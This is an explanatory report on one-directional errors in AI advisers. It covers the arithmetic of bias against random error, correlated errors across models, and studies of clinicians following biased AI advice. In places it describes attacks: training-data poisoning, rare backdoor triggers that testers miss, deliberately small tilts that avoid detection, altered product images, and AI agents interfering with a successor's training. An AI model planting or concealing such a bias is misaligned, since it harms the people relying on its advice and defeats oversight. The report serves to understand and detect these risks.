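# One-directional errors in AI advisers and how attackers exploit them

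## What a directional error in an AI adviser is

An AI adviser is an AI system whose recommendation, estimate or ranking a person or another program acts on. Examples include a shopping assistant that picks a watch and a model that values contracts for a purchasing department. Every adviser makes mistakes. If an adviser's mistakes are in the same direction on average, one party keeps gaining from them while another keeps losing. This can happen even when the adviser is right, or nearly right, most of the time.

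In the running example, a company asks a purchasing adviser to appraise each contract that a supplier offers, then pays the appraised amount. The *signed error* is the appraisal minus the contract's true value. For a contract worth $100,000, an appraisal of $107,000 has a signed error of +7%, and an appraisal of $93,000 has one of −7%. If the average signed error over many contracts isn't zero, that average is the adviser's *directional bias*. In the example it is +1%, which favours the suppliers. The *random error* is what remains of each signed error after subtracting the directional bias. It varies from contract to contract and averages zero. In the example, its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 10% of contract value.

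On a $100,000 contract, the bias adds $1,000 to the appraisal, while random error typically moves it by $10,000 in either direction. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the adviser appraises about 54 contracts in 100 too high and 46 too low, a difference nobody would notice from a handful of invoices.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Statisticians often sum up an estimator's quality in its mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. It splits into two parts:

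mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each signed error is b + r, where b is the bias and r is the random part. Its square is b² + 2br + r². Over many cases, 2br averages to zero because r does, and r² averages to the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. For the purchasing adviser, with a bias of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 10, the mean squared error is 1² + 10² = 101. Its square root, the typical error, is about 10.05 percentage points. The bias contributes less than a hundredth of the mean squared error. A developer who removed it entirely would reduce the typical error only from 10.05 to 10 percentage points, and might well decide that the work had not been worth it.

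Squaring an error also removes its sign. An adviser with no bias and a slightly larger random error, 10.05% instead of 10%, gets the same mean squared error as the biased one. A plain accuracy score also ignores the direction of errors. Suppose a test marks an appraisal wrong if it misses the true value by more than a set margin, and two advisers each fail on 100 contracts out of 1,000. One overshoots on 50 and undershoots on 50, while the other overshoots on all 100. Both score 90%, even though the second adviser's errors consistently move money to the suppliers.

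The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, gives other reasons to distrust a high score on a benchmark (a standardized test for AI models): the test may be narrow, flawed or easy to game. But even a broad, sound test that is hard to game cannot distinguish the two advisers if it counts only how often they err, because that count omits the direction of their errors.

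Some measures do record direction. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on attacks against personal assistants, uses a second model to score each of an assistant's answers on a topic as +1 if it supports the topic, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral. Averaging such scores over many answers shows which way the assistant leans, which a count of mistakes would not show.

Measuring a directional error requires a reference point. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that bias has meaning only relative to a target, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test. Errors about contracts are fairly easy to measure because a market price or a later audit may supply the true value, though not always, and not quickly. Political bias is harder to measure. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) concede in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, that any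 assessment of ideological bias involves a subjective judgment about what counts as neutral.

An analyst also has to decide which errors count as positive. An adviser might value one supplier's contracts 4% too high and its rival's 4% too low. If the two suppliers sell the same number of contracts, the average error is zero, even though every error helps the first supplier. To detect this bias, the analyst has to count an error as positive when it favours that supplier, whether the valuation was too high or too low.

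### Two kinds of consistency

People sometimes complain that a model is "consistently wrong", and the phrase can mean two quite different things.

A directional error can be a wrong answer that the model keeps giving. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took questions that a language model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each, with some randomness. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. In the model families they tested, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A method that detects errors by looking for disagreement among the samples did roughly as well as guessing on the self-consistent errors, and often worse.

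An AI adviser has a directional bias when its errors over many different questions all favour one party. Its errors are self-consistent when it gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked the same question. Either fault can occur without the other. An adviser that values one contract 8% too high every time, and another 8% too low every time, makes self-consistent errors that average zero. A different adviser might return a new figure on every attempt, so that none of its errors are self-consistent, while its figures centre on a point 1% above the truth.

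Hägele and colleagues use the same formula, bias² plus variance, but define the terms differently. They sample a model's answers to the same question, usually at least 30 times, and call the part of the error that recurs "bias" and the part that changes between attempts "variance". Because they square the bias for each question before adding up over questions, a recurring error of 8% too high on one question and 8% too low on another both add to the total. In this report, recurring errors that cancel across contracts count as random error.

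Hägele and colleagues' main result is that the longer a model reasons, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. They tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so the figures may not carry over to current models. Even if they do, a high share of variance does little to protect the buyer. If all of the purchasing adviser's random error changed from one attempt to the next, its errors would be 99% variance on their measure, but the 1% tilt would still affect every contract. The buyer could reduce the variance by averaging several appraisals of each contract, but this would not reduce the tilt.

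### How a language model becomes an adviser

A purchasing adviser today would most likely be a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Its answers are shaped by several stages of training, any of which can introduce a tilt. Unless another source is cited, the account below follows *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

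The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text by predicting how each passage continues. Developers collect much of this text from the public internet. The resulting base model contains a lot of information about contracts but has not been trained to give advice.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. For the purchasing adviser, these might be old contracts, each with an expert's appraisal.

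*Preference tuning* trains the model towards answers that people, or another model, rated higher. Raters cannot score every answer that a model produces in training, so developers usually collect a limited number of comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. The reward model scores each new answer, and the adviser learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model may also learn to give high scores to the kinds of answers that raters wrongly preferred.

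*Distillation* transfers what one model has learned to another by training a "student" model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, on the outputs of a "teacher" model. USCC notes that the student skips much of the training that the teacher went through. The student may also pick up the teacher's faults, which is why *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) studies advertising that an attacker plants in a teacher to reach its students.

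*Retrieval* happens after training, when a user asks a question. A separate search system finds relevant documents, such as recent prices and the supplier's brochure, and adds them to the model's input for use in its answer. These documents can change the advice considerably without changing the model, and some may come from people who have a stake in the advice.

### Who gains, and how

The most obvious attacker is an outside seller. Sellers already write the product pages, offers and brochures that advisers read, so they need no access to the model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests this on shopping advice by giving models a screenshot of search results for smart watches. One listing's photo showed a candy watch, altered so that a model would process it much like a picture of an Apple Watch. Such alterations could promote an attacker's product or damage a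 competitor's. Other outsiders may care more about opinions than sales. The attacker in *MEMORY Wins All* only posts comments on social media, and reaches every assistant that summarizes them.

States have wider aims and larger budgets. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to tamper with a model's training, for instance so that policymakers receive briefings that favor a foreign government's interests. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. An employee may act for a foreign service, out of conviction or over a grievance, and an executive may be able to override controls that would stop anyone else. They also list terrorist organizations and AI agents that have developed their own goals and might interfere with the training of a successor.

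The operator, who runs the adviser and offers it to others, could also introduce a directional error. For example, a marketplace that earns a commission from suppliers could bias its purchasing adviser slightly in their favor. It would not have to break into anything, and the buyer would have trouble telling the deliberate bias from an accidental flaw.

Banerjee and Aarne are sceptical about attackers who are only after money. They consider a scheme in which someone poisons the training of a financial model so that it favours certain securities, buys those securities in advance and profits when the advice moves the price. They doubt that it would pay, because the effect on actual trades is hard to predict, the timing is difficult, regulators watch for unusual trading, and simpler crimes bring in more. Their doubt seems reasonable for an attack on the training of a leading model, but it is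 much less convincing for the seller with an altered photo, who has small costs and profits as soon as the next order comes in.

All of these parties can gain by planting a bias or by finding and using one that is already there. One way to plant a bias is *poisoning*, which means deliberately adding or altering training data or feedback to change what a model learns. As an example of using an existing bias, a supplier who submits enough offers may notice that the purchasing adviser overvalues contracts with long service guarantees, and start including long guarantees in every offer. The supplier hasn't tampered with the adviser, and every offer may be truthful.

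The distinction predates today's chatbots. In 2018 the World Economic Forum's *Hackers, AI and the risk from deliberate bias* warned of attackers who secretly insert bias into training data, and of attackers who knowingly keep using biased data sets. The second group could always claim they didn't know about the bias. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, also counts exploiting or amplifying an existing bias as an attack. Its example of an unplanted bias is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which reportedly learned from past résumés to mark down those containing terms such as "women's".

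### Always-on bias, triggered bias and sabotage

A planted bias can be *always-on*, present in every relevant answer, or *triggered*, appearing only when the input has a particular feature. Security researchers call the mechanism behind a triggered bias a backdoor. The purchasing adviser could reach its average bias of +1% by adding 1% to every appraisal, or by adding 20% to the one contract in twenty that has a certain phrase in its delivery terms and treating the rest fairly. In the second case, a tester whose sample contains no contract with that phrase would find no bias. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is why an attacker needs the trigger to be rare in normal use.

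Banerjee and Aarne consider always-on political bias the least worrying form of subversion, their word for making a model serve an attacker. They argue that evaluators can detect it by questioning the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. This is probably true of a strong lean in written answers that a reader can judge. A 1% overvaluation underneath a 10% random error is harder to detect, because no single appraisal looks odd and the tester needs true values, or some substitute for them, to compare against. In the long run, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model that would work for an attacker without any trigger and adapt its behaviour to escape detection.

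Sabotage, in their terms, is an attack that only makes a model worse. It might raise the purchasing adviser's random error from 10% to 20%, which would cause the buyer trouble without favouring any supplier. A saboteur can still have a motive. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical company that releases bad data in the hope that its competitors will train on it. Vassilev and colleagues make a related distinction between attacks that disrupt reliable access to a system and integrity violations, in which the system's output serves the attacker's objective. Sabotage is easier to catch than a bias because it damages the performance that ordinary tests measure. Doubling the random error would raise the adviser's typical error from about 10% to about 20%, whereas the 1% bias raised it by 0.05 percentage points.

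## Why errors in one direction do more harm than random errors

The purchasing adviser's 1% bias accounts for a tiny part of its mean squared error, but over many contracts the random errors largely cancel while the bias adds up.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the company buys 10,000 contracts, each worth $100,000, and pays whatever the adviser says they are worth. If the adviser has a 1% bias toward overvaluing them, the bias adds $1,000 per contract, or $10 million in total. This total grows in proportion to the number of contracts.

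The total of the random errors grows more slowly. If the errors are independent, meaning that the error on one contract doesn't help predict the error on the next, their variances add, so the total has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. For 10,000 contracts with σ = 10%, the total's standard deviation is 10 contracts' worth, or $1 million, and the total is as likely to help the company as to hurt it.

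| Contracts | Total from the bias | Typical total from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $10 million |

The two totals are equal when nb = σ√n, which gives n = (σ/b)². For the purchasing adviser that is 100 contracts, at which point the company still has about one chance in six of having underpaid overall. After 10,000 contracts, it could have underpaid overall only if its random errors added up to at least ten standard deviations in its favour, which practically never happens. The company may still not know that it is overpaying, because reliably detecting a bias this small would require the true values of several hundred contracts.

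A larger random error only delays the crossover. With a random error of 20%, it comes after 400 contracts. With the original 10% random error and a bias of 0.1%, it comes after 10,000 contracts. That is a lot for one purchasing department, but a marketplace that handles a million purchases a day reaches that number in about a quarter of an hour.

The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the adviser relies on an outdated steel price, so that a small part of its error is the same on every contract that year. If that common part has a standard deviation of 1%, it typically adds up to 100 contracts' worth over 10,000 contracts, as much as the bias does. Its direction is unpredictable and may reverse next year, but until then it accumulates just as the bias does.

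### Choosing between two bidders

Advisers often recommend one option over another instead of setting a price. A small bias then matters only in a *near-tie*, a decision between options that are almost equally good.

Suppose the company asks the adviser to choose between bidders A and B for each of the 10,000 contracts. Let d be the true value of A's offer minus that of B's, as a percentage of contract value, and suppose d is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10% and +10%. The adviser has no random error, but it adds 1% to A's score.

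The adviser chooses wrongly only when B's offer is better by less than 1%. That is one percentage point out of a range of 20, so the adviser is right 95% of the time. But all its errors favour A, so A wins 5,500 contracts instead of 5,000.

The buyer loses little. In the 500 wrong choices, B's offer was better by 0 to 1%, or 0.5% on average, so the total loss is 2.5 contracts' worth, which is $250,000 out of $1 billion.

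If d ranges from −w to +w, and the tilt b is smaller than w, the general formulas are:

A's extra share of the contracts = b / 2w

buyer's average loss per contract = (b / 2w) × (b / 2) = b² / 4w

A's gain therefore grows in proportion to b, and the buyer's loss in proportion to b², so halving the tilt halves A's gain but cuts the buyer's loss to a quarter. With a tilt of 0.1%, A gains 50 contracts worth $5 million in revenue, while the buyer loses $2,500. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has good reason to keep the tilt small.

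B bears most of the loss, with 500 fewer contracts, and it can't see the adviser's scores. The buyer can see them but has lost too little to look for a problem. It may lose more in the long run, for instance if B stops bidding and A can raise its prices.

The even spread of d simplifies the arithmetic, but the rule doesn't depend on it. The effect of a small tilt depends on how many decisions are near-ties. If the two offers never differed by more than 2%, the same 1% tilt would move 2,500 contracts to A instead of 500.

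An adviser that tosses a coin before each decision, and adds 1% to A or B depending on the result, would also be right 95% of the time and cost the buyer $250,000. But A and B would each lose about 250 contracts to its mistakes, so neither would gain overall.

Most real advisers would have both faults. As long as the errors stay within the range of d, the buyer's average loss is (b² + σ²) / 4w, where σ now describes the random error in the comparison between A and B. The numerator is the mean squared error, so a buyer who picks the adviser with the lowest mean squared error is minimizing its own average loss. But A's extra share is b / 2w regardless of the random error, so the buyer's choice may not reduce it.

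### When a near-tie is expensive

The b² rule holds because a buyer who picks the worse of two nearly equal offers loses little. In some decisions, though, every wrong choice causes the same loss, however close the scores were. The expected loss then grows in proportion to b, as A's gain does. If each of the 500 wrong choices had cost the buyer the full value of a contract, the buyer would have lost the value of 500 contracts instead of 2.5.

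An AI adviser might score how likely it is that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, and a hospital might admit everyone who scores 20 or more out of 100. If the adviser scores one group of patients a point too low, the hospital will send home those who should have scored between 20 and 21. Their scores are close to those of patients it rightly sends home, but a missed heart attack can be fatal. A small shift would do little harm on average if the cutoff were exactly where the expected harm of admitting a patient equals that of sending the patient home. Hospitals can't count on having found that point, and even if they have, a patient can die because of the shift.

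Security breaks the rule in another way, because attackers choose which cases the adviser receives. Suppose a filter blocks any file whose danger score is above a limit, and it scores one type of file a point too low. The error lets through only files of that type that should have scored above the limit by a point or less. Few ordinary files may fall in that range, but an attacker can revise a malicious file until it does, and a single file may be enough to get into a network.

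### Asking the same adviser again

Asking the adviser the same question E times and averaging the answers leaves the bias unchanged, but divides the variance of the random error by E, provided that the random error changes from one attempt to the next.

If all the purchasing adviser's random error changed in this way, averaging 25 appraisals of each contract would reduce it from 10% to 2%. The bias would still be 1%, so it would overtake the random error after 4 contracts instead of 100. The company would get more accurate appraisals, but most of the remaining error over a year would favour the suppliers.

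Hägele and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic with the model o4-mini. They collected 320 of its answers to each question in GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, but the bias did not change.

Averaging can also make a biased choice look more certain. Suppose A's and B's offers are exactly equal and the adviser has a 1% tilt toward A and a random error of 3%. It recommends A about 63% of the time, so a buyer who asks a few times will probably see that the decision is close. If the buyer averages 25 scores before each recommendation, A wins about 95% of the time, and the buyer could mistake that consistency for evidence that A's offer is better.

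How much averaging helps depends on how much of a model's error changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure this as variance's share of the total error, which they call *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if every error recurs in the same form and 1 if the errors have no consistent part. Besides Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, they tested o3-mini and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes, on tasks including multiple-choice tests, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

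Hägele and colleagues checked whether error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning because harder questions require more reasoning and also produce more scattered errors. They split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had more error-incoherence despite similar accuracy.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

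All of these figures measure consistency within a question, not whether a model's errors on different questions favour the same party.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that most of the Anthropic paper's experiments show consistency staying the same or improving as models grow. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, defended its more mixed conclusion in a reply, pointing out that two of the three main comparisons show error-incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of those two is a toy mathematical task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations. The evidence for language models answering questions is the mixed Qwen3 result.

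RobertM also asks whether anyone should be reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would score as extremely incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this would be a much better position, because the model would not pursue any wrong goal consistently across copies or over time. For an adviser, the answer depends on how many decisions it informs. If the bias had the same direction in every case, its accumulated effect would overtake that of the random error after (σ/b)² = a billion cases. A single company could ignore a bias that small, but perhaps not the operator of a worldwide service.

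*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. It suggests that on many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can support more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions themselves, whichever model was answering. The “Hot Mess” experiments don't rule this out.

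In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) makes the criticism most relevant to biased advice. She argues that the method would miss a model whose outputs gradually drift from the truth in one direction while still looking consistent and passing standard checks. She has a commercial interest, because she founded a venture based on a method for detecting such drift. She also slightly overstates the case, since a recurring wrong answer does count as bias in the paper she criticizes wherever the right answer is known. Her objection is strongest for the many questions an adviser handles in practice that have no known right answer.

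Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their test tasks matched what the developers wanted, but they worry about badly specified objectives. They expect the bias from such objectives to dominate the error as models become more capable, because the other parts of the error shrink.

### Asking a different model

If repeating the question doesn't remove a bias, the buyer might consult a second model from another company. That helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

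Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models (Helm) and one with 349 (HuggingFace). For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. The average was 60% on Helm, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on HuggingFace, where guessing would give 13%. Part of the excess arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a buyer who takes agreement between models as confirmation can be misled by shared errors whatever their cause.

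Choosing another developer made little difference. In the researchers' statistical model, when two models were both wrong, a pair from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on HuggingFace, than an otherwise similar pair from different companies. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the predicted agreement was about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Company names can also be misleading. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

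The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. If more accurate models still share more of their errors, current models share even more than those tested, but these data can't show whether the pattern has held.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to what an adviser does. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. This probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common, because any mistake by the human rater affects both models' differences.

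Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.65 means that a second purchasing adviser would reduce random error only slightly. Averaging two advisers with independent random errors of 10% gives an error of 7.1%. At a correlation of 0.65, the error is 9.1%, and adding more advisers could not bring it below 8.1%. If both advisers have a 1% bias towards suppliers, their average has the same bias. A second adviser with a bias in the other direction would cancel some of it, but the buyer would have to know in advance that the two biases were opposite.

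Shared errors also affect people who deal with many firms. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had ranked them at random. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable. In a further simulation, firms did best at hiring strong candidates when they used the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, so a worse adviser isn't worth choosing just because it is different.

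Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked correct answers as wrong when it would have answered differently. A company that used such a judge to choose its purchasing adviser could end up with one that shares the judge's mistakes.

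Combining models' judgments can even make them less accurate. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of US primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with an estimate of how much each teacher had added to students' learning that year. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge often made the ratings a poorer guide to what students had learned, and so did counting only the cases in which three models agreed. If the models misjudge good teaching in the same way, combining them removes their individual errors but not the shared one.

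Hardy and Kim also estimated where the differences in squared error came from. The choice of model accounted for about 7%, the wording of the prompt for 2%, and particular pairings of model and prompt for another 2%. They conclude that switching models or rewording the prompt is unlikely to be a reliable fix.

That conclusion is reasonable, although the small percentages don't prove that all models make the same errors. The largest share that the analysis could attribute to a definite source, 19%, came from particular models misjudging particular aspects of particular lessons, and such errors could partly average out. Hardy and Kim found evidence of a shared direction in a second analysis, which kept the sign of each error. The share that depended only on the lesson and the aspect being rated, and not on the model or prompt, then rose substantially from 4%. The models tended to be wrong in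 the same direction about the same piece of teaching, even when the sizes of their errors differed. The estimates are rough (the plausible range for the effect of prompts runs from 0 to 58%), and the measure of students' learning is noisy.

### Making every machine agree

The models in these studies shared errors by accident, but an attacker can also cause shared errors deliberately. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a case outside AI, in which malware with components dated to 2005 changed parts of certain engineering programs as Windows loaded them, so that they produced wrong numbers. SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, checked the malware's search patterns against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and they were specialized tools for precise calculations in fields such as civil engineering and physics.

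An engineer who repeated a calculation on a clean computer would have found the discrepancy. But fast16 also copied itself to other machines on the same network, so a second computer was likely to give the same wrong result. SentinelLABS believes the attackers intended this, which fits the design, although it has no record of their plans.

Symantec's *Fast16* later identified two of the target programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware's main routines interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when an explosion compresses it, as in a nuclear weapon. In the terms used for AI advisers, this was a triggered bias, so an engineer who tested an infected machine on a car crash would have got the right answer.

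The errors also all ran in the same direction, because the malware always lowered the values it altered. SentinelLABS had described the errors as small, but Symantec found that some routines could cut a value to 10% or even 1% of the true figure. In the 1% case, the cut grew gradually and reached its full size only at a density of 60. A simulation that reached a density of 33 would have shown pressures about 10% too low, making the uranium look easier to compress than it was. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) had already described a similar curve, with values untouched up to one threshold, reduced along a straight line after it, and fixed beyond a second. Reversemode guessed that the attackers wanted engineers to believe a material was stronger than it was, but Symantec's finding about uranium now looks more likely.

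No one has proven who wrote fast16. Its name appears in leaked files from the US National Security Agency, on a list of software that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, with an instruction to carry on. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and says that its operators used it against Iran.

It is also unclear how well the deception worked. Symantec points out that changing a few output values while leaving related ones alone creates inconsistencies that an expert might notice. It also found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers noticed strange results, blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, so the attackers extended fast16 to alter that version's results too.

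## How people and software agents act on biased advice

An adviser's bias does no harm until someone acts on the advice. Suppose that the company in the running example stops paying the appraised amount automatically. A purchasing manager now makes her own estimate of each contract, looks at the appraisal and settles on a price between the two. If w is the weight she gives the appraisal, then

bias in the price = w × adviser's bias + (1 − w) × manager's own bias

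If her own estimates are unbiased and she gives the appraisal half the weight, the company overpays by 0.5% on average instead of 1%. If the appraisals look sensible for months and she stops making her own estimates, the weight w rises to 1 and the company overpays by the full 1% on average.

Experiments on bad advice usually count how often people adopt a wrong suggestion and rarely measure w directly. The adviser's errors follow a rule in some experiments and are only occasional in others.

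### Trust and reduced checking

Psychologists call people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestions *automation bias*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that guides what happens to the patient next. Beside each image they saw a category that the researchers presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, but the errors didn't consistently favour one diagnosis.

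| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. That could reflect growing trust or just practice. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the trust. It also didn't measure how well the radiologists would have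 done without suggestions.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, for *Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study. The readers examined mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each one. A July 2026 radiology news report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, covers the results for 60 cases. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

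Readers also looked slightly less closely at those cases. They fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Such small changes probably can't explain the whole drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at a suspicious area much as before but decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

In these cases, the tool missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. The readers followed the misses but often dismissed the false alarms. When the tool wrongly flagged a healthy woman, they correctly cleared her 39% of the time, up from 21% without the tool. Perhaps a low score beside a mark reassured them. An adviser with balanced errors can therefore lead people to err in one direction if they question one kind of mistake more than the other. This was a pilot study with few readers and an unusually high share of difficult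 cases, so the percentages don't describe ordinary screening.

### When the errors follow a rule

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested systematically biased advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

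In the study that Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI advice, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

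| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

If these gains and losses held in a hospital, a tool without explanations would do more harm than good once its bias affected about one case in five (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%). The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the loss came mainly from reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. One would expect this error from a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80.

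For the patients over 80, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that she and her colleagues had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. But the heatmaps reduced the loss by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't rule out that heatmaps recover more than half of the loss, or that they make it slightly worse.

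### Recommending an action or describing a risk

The wording of advice may matter more than an explanation attached to it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the call summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

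One group saw no AI advice. The others saw advice from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in either an unbiased version or one that suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive (a flag marking the call as carrying a risk of violence).

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. For example, if clinicians had called the police for 30% of the white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they would have called for about 40% of the African-American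 men.

With descriptive flags from the same biased model, the differences disappeared or were too small to distinguish from chance. Adam and colleagues recommend this form of advice because it leaves people room to use their own judgment. But the flags worked partly because people paid little attention to them. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, it multiplied non-experts' odds of doing so by 2.87. An equivalent flag multiplied the odds by 1.18, which could be chance. In the purchasing example's terms, descriptive advice lowered w, which reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad.

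Clinicians did better, following the unbiased model's flags to some extent (odds ratio 1.57) and ignoring the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many callers that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, a subtler bias might have influenced them. The estimates are also imprecise. For African-American men, the confidence interval for clinicians who saw biased flags goes up to 1.65, so these flags could have had as large an effect as the prescriptive advice.

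### After the adviser has gone

A company that discovers a bias in its AI adviser will probably replace the adviser, but its staff may have learned the same bias. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified simulated medical samples, and some of these people had help from a systematically biased AI. Those who had help made the same errors as the AI, and kept making them after the researchers took the AI away.

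A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, used an AI that made errors on only one kind of tissue sample. Participants classified ten of these samples with its help and later five more on their own. Warning people that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. This is encouraging, but the participants were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task, with no established habits to rely on.

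People can also pick up an AI's bias when making simpler judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with a biased AI amplified people's own biases more than interacting with other people did. Many participants were unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

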